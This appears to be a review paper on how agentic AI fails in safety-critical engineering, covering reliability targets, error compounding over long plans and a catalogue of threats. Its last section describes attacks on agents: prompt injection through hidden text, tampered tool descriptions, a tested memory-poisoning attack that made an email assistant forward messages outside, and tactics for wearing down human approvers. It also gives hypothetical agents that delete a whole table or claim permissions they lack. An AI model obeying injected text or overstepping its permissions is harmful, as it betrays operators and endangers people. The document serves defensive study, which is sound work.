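# Threats and Failure Modes of Agentic AI in Safety-Critical Engineering

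## Agents, safety-critical engineering and the meaning of failure

An agentic system runs a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of writing to continue a text) in a loop. It observes its surroundings, plans, calls outside software or equipment, acts, and uses the results in its next step. Engineers now propose or test such systems for power grids; vehicles, robots and drones; large computing centres; and communication networks. A wrong action in any of these can injure people or shut down a service that others depend on. All four fields had definitions of failure and numerical targets for it long before language models arrived, and these apply to an agent as much as to any other equipment.

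### One overloaded line

Suppose a power line rated at 100 megavolt-amperes is carrying 112. The excess current heats the line, and if nobody acts, it may sag or switch off and shift its load to neighbouring lines. An operator asks an agent to bring the flow back under the rating. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built for such tasks and tested in simulation on standard test networks. The researchers call it an exploration rather than a production-ready system. The figures in this example are imaginary, but the steps follow Grid-Agent's design where it covers them, as well as the ten stages into which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work.

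The agent first observes the network's layout, the positions of the switches, the power on each line and a list of violated limits. It then reasons about the cause, which might be that a parallel line is out of service and its power has moved onto this one. Next, it plans a response. Zhang and colleagues tell their planning model to first reroute power by opening or closing switches, then turn to batteries, and cut customers' supply only as a last resort. In the example, the agent decides to close switch 14 and discharge a battery near the far end of the line.

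To find out whether this will work, the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software or equipment. This one goes to a power-flow solver, a program that uses the laws of electricity to compute the voltages and flows for a given arrangement of the grid. Grid-Agent divides the work among several agents (one plans, another turns the plan into tool calls, and a third checks the outcome), so it also has a communication stage, in which the plan must pass intact from one agent to the next. The solver works on a copy of the network and returns a flow of 94, which the agent writes into its memory for later steps to use.

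The checking agent then validates the plan by analysing the whole network again, because a new route that brings the flow on one line down to 94 may overload another line or push a voltage out of range. If the plan fails, the system restores the earlier state (a rollback) and the planner tries again, up to a set number of rounds. If the plan passes, Grid-Agent writes a summary and stops, because its network exists only in software. On a real grid, the agent would then send a command to move a switch and monitor the line to check that the flow fell to 94. It would also log the request, the data, the tool calls and any approvals so that an investigator could reconstruct the episode. Every stage can go wrong. For example, a meter reading may be false or a log entry may be missing.

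A chatbot given the same request returns a paragraph of advice. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) calls such systems reactive because they complete the task in the prompt but neither carry out their answer nor test it against the world. The advice may well include a figure for the flow after switching, but the model generates that figure the same way it generates the surrounding text. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to training. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in that objective enforces the laws of circuits, so it produces right and wrong numbers equally fluently. The paper proposes solver grounding, in which trusted engineering software does the calculations while the model interprets the request and chooses the steps. It also requires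 an explicit check before any number reaches the operator. Solver grounding fixes the arithmetic but leaves the choice of steps to the model, and if the model chooses to close the wrong switch, the solver will still compute the effects accurately.

An engineer can write down in advance almost everything that conventional control software will do. A protective relay, for example, opens a circuit breaker when the current stays above a set value for a set time. Zhang and colleagues object, fairly, that fixed rules and purely numerical methods adapt badly to unforeseen events, and this is much of the reason for wanting an agent. But an agent adapts by composing sequences of actions that no engineer wrote or reviewed beforehand.

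Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, that the current edition (2010) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does not permit AI in these systems. Her reasons include that nobody can state a trained system's specification explicitly, that reviewers cannot go through its code as they would with ordinary software, and that its behaviour is hard to predict. She also recounts that engineers raised some of the same objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s, and that industry found ways to use them safely. The same may happen with agents, and a 2024 document from the international standards bodies already sketches uses of AI in safety functions. The parallel is loose, though, because a programmable controller runs a program that somebody wrote and can read.

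### Hazards, limits and the three senses of "it went wrong"

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property, the environment or an essential service. Lundteigen uses the international vocabulary's definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk". This definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The overloaded line is a hazard even though it has hurt nobody so far, because it may cool down in the evening when demand drops or sag into a tree on a hot afternoon.

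Safe operating limits are the bounds on physical or operational quantities within which a system must stay. For a grid, the main ones in Zhang and colleagues' formulation come down to two conditions:

S_ij ≤ S_ij,max for every line between nodes i and j

V_min ≤ V_i ≤ V_max at every node i

where S is the power flow on the line and V the voltage. An operational design domain is a wider notion: the conditions for which engineers designed a system and under which they have shown that it works. For the line agent these might be networks up to a certain size, with up-to-date switch data and no more than one line out of service. Al-Refai and colleagues, drawing on the automotive standard ISO 21448, name two duties that come with such a domain. The system must detect that it has left the domain, and it must then fall back on something safe. An agent can respect every limit and still be outside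 its domain, for instance in a storm that has brought down three lines at once. Nobody then knows whether its next plan will respect the limits too.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes three things that people call "failure" in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

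Suppose a technician typed 120 instead of 100 as the line's rating in a database. The wrong entry is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the agent looks up the rating, the fault becomes active, and the agent's memory holds a false limit, which is an error. Often the error causes no failure, because the flow stays at 80 all year or somebody corrects the entry. But if the agent plans for a flow of 115 and the checking agent consults the same entry, the plan passes, the line overheats, and the system has failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. The failure of one system is also a fault for whatever depends on it, such as the hospital at the end of the line.

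Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. This matters more for agents than for relays, because part of an agent's specification is an English sentence. An agent told to relieve an overloaded power line, for example, could satisfy that instruction by cutting off the whole district.

A failure mode is a way a system can fail to do what people require of it. Avižienis and colleagues classify failure modes by criteria that include whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether anyone receives a warning, and how severe the consequences are. If an agent halts and raises an alarm, the operator knows it has failed and can take over. But if it confidently reports a wrong value for a flow, the failure is unsignalled, and the operator cannot detect it without rerunning the solver.

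### Failure targets

Mature engineering accepts that systems sometimes fail, ranks failures by severity, and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each rank. Under IEC 61508, a team lists the hazardous events, estimates how often each would occur and how bad it would be, and compares the resulting risk with what the authorities or the company accept. If the risk is too high, the team assigns part of the needed reduction to a safety function, a specific job such as opening a breaker before a line overheats. That function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously as part of normal operation, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. The table gives Lundteigen's figures, and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs publishes the same ranges for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

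| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper bound in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | one in 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | one in 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | one in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and exclude it, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling relies on it.

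Researchers who test agents usually report the share of tasks completed rather than the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A rough estimate of that rate is n × f × d, where n is the number of tasks the agent carries out per hour, f is the fraction it fails, and d is the fraction of those failures that are dangerous and slip past every check. If an agent does one task an hour, succeeds 99% of the time, and has one dangerous, undetected failure in every hundred failures, the rate is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the ceiling for SIL 1. To get under the ceiling, the agent would need either a success rate above 99.9% or added checks outside the model that catch more than 90% of those dangerous failures. A success rate alone is not enough to determine whether an agent is safe enough, because it does not include d.

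A low enough hourly failure rate would not by itself earn an agent a safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL applies to a single safety function, never to a whole system. It also brings requirements for design, tools, procedures and testing, partly because, as Lundteigen notes, the hourly rate does not capture every type of failure. In many plants, an agent would be part of the ordinary control system, with a separate safety function as a backup. The hourly rates are most relevant to an agent when safety depends on its continuous correct behaviour and nothing else would catch a mistake.

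### Grades of authority

How much protection an agent needs depends on what it may do without human approval. At the lowest level, it might recommend closing switch 14, and the operator decides whether to close it. At the next level, the agent prepares the command and waits for a person to release it. At the highest level, it issues the command without waiting for approval.

The boundaries between advising, acting with approval and acting alone are not firm. Al-Refai and colleagues note that advice can shape an operator's decision under time pressure. Approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver can disagree, and someone with thirty seconds and only the agent's own summary has little chance to do so. Acting alone becomes unsafe when the agent's authority exceeds what anyone has verified or can stop in time. The usual solution is bounded autonomy, in which the agent may act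 alone only within limits enforced outside the model. For vehicles and robots, Al-Refai and colleagues want authority to increase in steps and to end as soon as the planner leaves the conditions under which engineers have validated it.

Agents in safety-critical engineering differ a good deal in how much they do without a human. In power grids, a language model named GAIA advises dispatchers, who make the final decision. α³-Bench, a test framework for drones, has an agent carry out missions in dialogue with a human operator while obeying altitude limits and avoiding no-fly zones. In computing centres, agents monitor the machines, detect crashes and start the recovery themselves. Network operators can type what they want in ordinary language, and software translates this into a configuration the network can execute.

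### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about how such agents fail rest on five kinds of evidence. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, for example how often a plan of twenty steps succeeds if each step has a given chance of error, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold. Controlled tests can isolate a cause, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, but their results apply only to the kinds of task tested. Most tests of grid agents, as Al-Refai and colleagues observe, use benchmark networks, curated tasks or historical records, which do not fully capture corrupted measurements or cascading failures. The tests are also small. If an agent completes 100 independent tasks without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. Supporting a claim of SIL 1 would take about 300,000 tasks without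 a failure, assuming that the agent does one task an hour and every failure is dangerous. Fault records show which defects occur in real use and in which components. They yield a failure rate only if somebody also counted the hours of operation, as plants with certified safety systems do when they recalculate their failure rates from logged faults. An incident report can establish that a chain of events is possible and how it unfolded, but not how common it is, since near misses that nobody notices go unreported. Reviews can reveal that separate fields repeatedly encounter the same problem, but they inherit the weaknesses of the studies they collect, and two reviews may agree only because they cover the same papers.

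## Theory: how errors grow over a long plan

Relieving one overloaded power line might take an agent ten steps. Restoring supply to a district after a storm could take a hundred, and every extra step is another chance to go wrong. The simplest estimate supposes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that a mistake at one step has no bearing on the others, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plan. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

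P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly, its chance of successfully completing a 100-step plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest plan that an agent can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Making one-tenth as many mistakes allows a plan ten times as long, so small gains in accuracy can greatly extend what an agent can do. But when failure is dangerous, the agent must be far more accurate. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

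If a checker examines every step and catches and repairs 90% of the mistakes, without ever spoiling a correct step, the error rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The 100-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

That result assumes the checker's misses are random. Suppose instead that common-cause failures make it miss half of the agent's mistakes, for example because both run on the same language model and misread the instruction in the same way. The checker still catches 90% of the other half. It therefore misses 55 of every 100 mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 per step and a success rate of 0.9945¹⁰⁰, or about 57.6%. Even if the checker caught every mistake in the other half, the success rate would rise only to 60.6%. An engineer would gain far more from a checker whose failures have different causes from the agent's.

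### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count in real work, since one tool call may be trivial and the next decisive. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counts minutes instead, and specifically the minutes a person would need for the task. He assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes (a constant hazard, in the language of survival analysis). Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

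P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps and p = 2^(−1/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord took his data from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same ones. METR fits a curve of success against human time and reads off the 50% time horizon (h in the formula) and the 80% time horizon. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32h, because setting 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25). Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, and he offered it as a rough starting point.

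Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fits the half-life formula poorly. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's fitted curve put the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 6%, while METR's curve gives 20%.

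Earlier models also fell short of the prediction, but by less. The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, where a forum user relayed METR's results. Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord. The last row, for Claude Opus 4.6, uses METR's newer tasks, and its 80% value is approximate.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
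|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 231 | a little over 60 |

### Why the prediction misses

Some of the gap comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure, corrected in March 2026, that had made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 80% horizon and, for strong models, raised the 50% horizon. But the gap remains in the figures for Opus 4.6, which postdate the correction.

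A larger part of the discrepancy may come from failures on very easy tasks. METR's curve assumes that success becomes almost certain as tasks get short, so a few failures on tasks of a minute or two flatten the whole curve. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of just under 3 hours, so most of the discrepancy disappears. But the failures were real, and if an agent has a small chance of failing at any task, however trivial, breaking a job into shorter tasks will not remove that risk.

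Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses of how long tasks take humans are within a factor of four of the true value, and that this noise lowers 80% horizons and raises the highest 50% horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set to 228, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. On the enlarged set, METR re-estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

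The original interval was wider still, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is not far from 27. A reader of the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but half of those lasting four to sixteen. No curve that falls steadily with task length can reproduce that pattern, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on the particular tasks in each range. Similarly, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

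Another explanation keeps the half-life model for each individual task but lets the half-life vary between tasks. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks are harder per minute than others. If half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours, the agent succeeds half the time overall on tasks of just under two hours. A single half-life of that length would give an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, but the horizon for the mixture is about 21 minutes. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while the agent keeps succeeding on the easy ones at lengths where a single half-life would predict almost certain failure.

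### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change during a task. Its formula is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task proceeds if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents get past their difficulties as they go rather than accumulating errors, and that people do this better.

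Ord accepted the analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his constant-hazard model. With κ at 0.6, which Ord takes as typical of agents, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 to about 44 minutes. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high, and Ord was puzzled that the fitted κ for Opus 4.5 was not lower than for other models.

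He may have changed his mind too soon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, however good the data. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks rather than following one task as it gets longer. The mixture of easy and hard tasks above would look like a falling hazard although the hazard within each task is constant, and a suitable mixture could even hide a rising one.

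Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard two-hour task. The curve for two successes should therefore match the curve for one success at double the length. The multiple should be more than two if the hazard falls during a task and less than two if it rises. For the strongest models, the median multiple was about 1.3 on METR's original tasks and 1.4 on the enlarged set, which points to a rising hazard. None of the analyses Zhao counts as formal evidence found a falling hazard for any model.

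The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than it appears from those medians. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the pattern held for all five of the strongest models on the original tasks. On the enlarged set, it held for only three of the five models that allowed the comparison, and it vanished when he kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. As Zhao acknowledges, even a sound result could mean either that errors compound within a task or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

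The dispute matters in practice for short plans. From Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the half-life model predicts a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. With κ at 0.6, the prediction is about 15 seconds. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data equally well, but Ord notes that their predicted 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Safety integrity levels concern failures far rarer than one in a hundred, and nobody can extrapolate to them from this sort of data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

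The figures also do not apply to a control room. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. In other fields, METR found different horizons but a similar upward trend, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for five hours.

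### Mistakes that stay in the context

Testing whether errors compound requires lengthening a task while keeping everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

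Accuracy per turn had fallen along the way, and there were two possible causes. The growing length of the text might reduce accuracy, or the model's earlier mistakes might lead to new ones. The researchers separated the two by rewriting the record of past turns. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, any remaining decline had to come from length. When they inserted wrong answers at a chosen rate, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as that rate went up. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to predict the next piece of text is most likely to continue a record full of wrong sums with another wrong sum. For models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), length caused almost no decline over 100 turns, but these models still made more mistakes after a faulty record.

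Self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the first mistake, so it adds mistakes to failed runs without changing the chance of a flawless one. For example, if the error rate in a 100-step plan jumps from 1% to 5% per step after the first mistake, the chance of no mistakes is still 36.6%, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. A checker or an operator then has more to find and undo.

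Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning shifted these models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. It may also help that such models drop their earlier reasoning from the record and work out each turn afresh. Self-conditioning is therefore less of a risk with reasoning models, at least on tasks as regular as this one. In models that do not reason first, deleting the history reduced the effect, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it. Reasoning models also completed much longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, each with at least 80% accuracy.

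An early error can also affect the rest of a plan without any decline in the agent's reasoning. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong. A model can make a mistake at turn 10, add perfectly from turn 11 onwards, and still report a wrong total at turn 100. Similarly, an agent that has stored a false line rating can reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions.

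In imitation learning, a machine learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, such cascades can make the total number of errors grow with the square of the number of steps. The machine has practised only in situations that the expert got into, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. If mistakes occur with a small probability ε per step, about εT of them occur over T steps, and each spoils on average half of the plan, which gives roughly εT²/2 spoiled steps. With ε at 0.001, doubling the plan from 100 steps to 200 raises the average number of spoiled steps from about 5 to about 19.

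An agent that can recover from its mistakes does much better. If it recovers within five steps of any mistake, the 200-step plan loses at most about one step on average (200 × 0.001 × 5 = 1), and the loss grows only in proportion to the plan's length. Developers also train many modern agents partly by reward on their own attempts, including their mistakes, so these agents are not pure imitators. The square law describes what happens when an agent doesn't recover, so it is not a forecast for agents in general.

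### What the agent can repair

Mistakes in software are relatively easy to recover from. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent can retry after a failure. For such tasks pⁿ underestimates the chance of success, because a wrong step delays the plan but does not ruin it. An agent for a power grid can also retry while it works on a copy of the network, as working prototypes already do using rollback, but it can no longer retry freely once it sends a command to real equipment.

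Irreversible steps make the plan in the earlier example more likely to fail. Suppose 90 of the 100 steps are reversible, with a checker that repairs 90% of the mistakes, and the other 10 are commands that cannot be undone. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.999⁹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 83%, compared with 90.5% when every step was repairable. The ten irreversible steps contribute slightly more risk than the other ninety together. Checking such a command after it runs is too late, so it should be checked beforehand, through a simulation or an approval. Even then, the check helps only if the simulation matches the real network and the checker does not share the agent's mistake.

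### When an unreliable agent still lowers risk

The calculations so far assume that the agent does the work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that this is often the wrong way to judge one. He criticises LabSafety Bench, which tests whether language models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. By his account, its creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour replies that people miss hazards too, especially when tired or distracted. If the agent serves as a second check on a person, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it.

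Radpour illustrates the point with a person who spots 80% of hazards and an agent that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss a given hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, compared with 20% for the person alone. An agent that spots only 60% still lowers this to 8%. For an exhausted night-shift worker who spots half, the 70% agent reduces misses from 50% to 15%. Radpour assumed these numbers, but he also cites a study of medical diagnosis in which AI support cut the error rate from 22% to 12%.

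The argument is sound, and a fixed pass mark for the agent alone does not account for it, but the joint figure depends on the person and the agent making independent errors. If the agent misses half of the hazards that the person misses, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all hazards, and if it misses all of them, the agent adds nothing. Radpour has good reasons to expect different errors, since a language model does not get tired or grow used to a dangerous routine. But the chemist who studied safety manuals and the model trained on them may both miss an unusual hazard that rarely appears in those manuals.

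People may also become less careful once they have help. Suppose a person who spots 80% of hazards alone relaxes and spots only 60% when working with an agent. If the agent misses half of what the person misses, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, the same share the person missed alone. Radpour calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case. Over 30% of the researchers surveyed for LabSafety Bench reported moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions. Radpour reads this trust as a sensible hedge against human weakness, but it could equally be the start of such deference.

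Radpour's argument also covers only an agent that warns. A false warning wastes somebody's time, and he is right that this usually does less harm than a missed hazard. But when an agent operates a switch, its mistakes can create new hazards, and the person becomes the second check on the agent.

In many designs, that second check is another language model. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that the errors of different models overlap substantially, and that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore does not guarantee independent errors, and replacing both models with better ones may make their remaining mistakes more alike.

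Using the same model twice is worse, because it tends to fail on the same tasks each time. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all fail only once in 64 times. Zhao cites a broader analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. On the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, running it again and comparing the answers would not have helped, because none of the answers were correct.

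## Theory: a catalogue of threats along the agent's loop

The probabilities in the previous section don't distinguish between kinds of mistake, but engineers need to, because a stale meter reading and a forgotten repair crew require different safeguards. This section lists threats by where they can occur in the agent's loop. Qi and colleagues organize safeguards the same way: input checks for observation, verification against the constraints for planning, permission gates for action, and diagnostics for the review of results, with logging throughout. All ten threats below can arise without an attacker, though an attacker could cause any of them. The engineering examples are hypothetical, including those from a named source, unless the text describes a test.

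### From observation to tool call

A reading can be false when it arrives, or it can be accurate but too old. Power engineers can often detect false readings by checking that the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out. If the meters show 60 MW arriving and 45 MW leaving, at least one of them is wrong. A complete snapshot of the grid from an hour ago passes this test, and only its time stamp shows that it is out of date. Agents that work through a screen, as a human operator does, are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes attacks that place these instructions in text too small for a person to read, or in parts of a page outside the visible window.

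The agent may also misread its goal. Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, catalogued such failures in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi et al., April 2025). In one hypothetical example, a user discussing one database record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In a laboratory example, an agent told to make a harmful compound goes ahead while people are in the room because it prioritises the experiment over their safety. Similarly, an agent asked to save energy overnight for a telephone company could switch off the mast that carries emergency calls.

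In prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text or images in its inputs as instructions. For example, a sentence in a supplier's maintenance report might tell it to disable a protection setting. Bryan and colleagues consider this potentially the most significant failure mode, because every agent that reads outside material is exposed to it and it can lead to other failures. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the underlying problem is authority, because the system cannot reliably distinguish the people entitled to give it orders from the documents it reads. They want software outside the model to enforce that distinction.

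A plan can be impossible even if each step is sensible. Suppose an agent plans to cover the evening peak by discharging a battery at 10 MW from six o'clock until ten. That takes 40 MWh, but the battery holds 25 MWh and runs out at half past eight. An ordinary power-flow solver would not detect the problem, because it computes one moment at a time, and the plan works at any moment before half past eight. Solver grounding catches this mistake only if the agent also uses a tool that tracks stored energy.

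The agent can next make errors when it calls a tool. It may pick the wrong tool or give the right one the wrong values. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that runs a physical experiment, invents a melting point that is too high, and damages the equipment by heating the material to that temperature. An agent makes the same sort of mistake if it enters 5,000, meaning kilowatts, into a controller that expects megawatts. Poorly designed tools make errors more likely. For example, if the command to open a breaker is "toggle breaker" instead of "open breaker", an agent that sends it, receives no acknowledgement and sends it again will close the breaker it has just opened.

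TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives three causes of tool misuse: ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Only the last implies an attacker. Controlled tests could measure how often each leads to misuse. An attacker may also target the tool itself. Agents learn what a tool does from a plain-language description, and Microsoft warns that someone who tampers with that description can change an agent's behaviour without altering any code.

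### Memory and messages

Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an email assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They emailed it an instruction to forward its future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant, which chose what to remember, stored the instruction. In the first trial, it forwarded 4 of 10 relevant emails and missed the other six because it had not consulted its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to search its memory before every reply, it forwarded more than 80%. Ten emails are too few to give precise rates, but the increase makes sense because an agent that consults its memory more often will also act more often on a false entry. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its general performance would not have raised suspicion.

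On a power grid, the planted memory might be a note that a line's rating has gone up. Kasneci and Kasneci call such memories "silently authoritative" because the agent later treats them as established knowledge.

Losing a memory can be worse. Suppose an operator tells an agent in the morning that a crew is working on a line. By the afternoon, the software has condensed the older parts of the long session record into a summary that omits the crew. The agent sees an idle line next to a heavily loaded one and closes the idle line's breaker. Power companies guard against the same lapse in people by putting locks and tags on the equipment. An agent needs an equivalent outside the model, such as a register of crews at work that blocks the command regardless of what the agent remembers.

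When several agents share the work, each depends on what the others report. One agent may report a switch as closed because the control software accepted the command, when in fact the mechanism has jammed. An estimate may lose its label as agents pass it along, so that a later agent takes it for a measurement. Bryan and colleagues also describe a system that ends its run when an agent's output finishes with the word STOP. An attacker could end the run with a crafted prompt, and an agent could presumably end it by accident if its output finished with a quoted operator's note that ends in the same word. Microsoft's 2026 update adds the case of an agent that claims permissions it does not have and a coordinating agent that does not check the claim.

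### Checks, commands, alarms and records

A checker that takes its data from the same source as the planner will approve the planner's mistakes, as with the false line rating in the database. A human approver who sees only the agent's own description of its next action has the same problem. In twelve months of authorised attacks on working systems, Microsoft's red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure mode. They wore people down with requests, broke harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless, and took advantage of systems that did not ask for approval every time. Microsoft now recommends that software compose the approval request from the actual tool calls.

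An agent's command may be reversible even when its consequences are not. If an agent closes a breaker by mistake, the breaker can reopen in a fraction of a second, but that is too late for someone touching the line. An agent can restart a computing job that it stopped by mistake, but without the saved state the job may have to repeat weeks of work. Rollback restores a system's settings, but engineers have to check separately whether it also repairs the damage.

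The agent may then miss an alarm because it is waiting for a long calculation to finish or because the alarm arrives among hundreds of routine messages. It may also detect the alarm but misinterpret it. For example, after opening a switch, it may mistake a real fault for the expected voltage dip.

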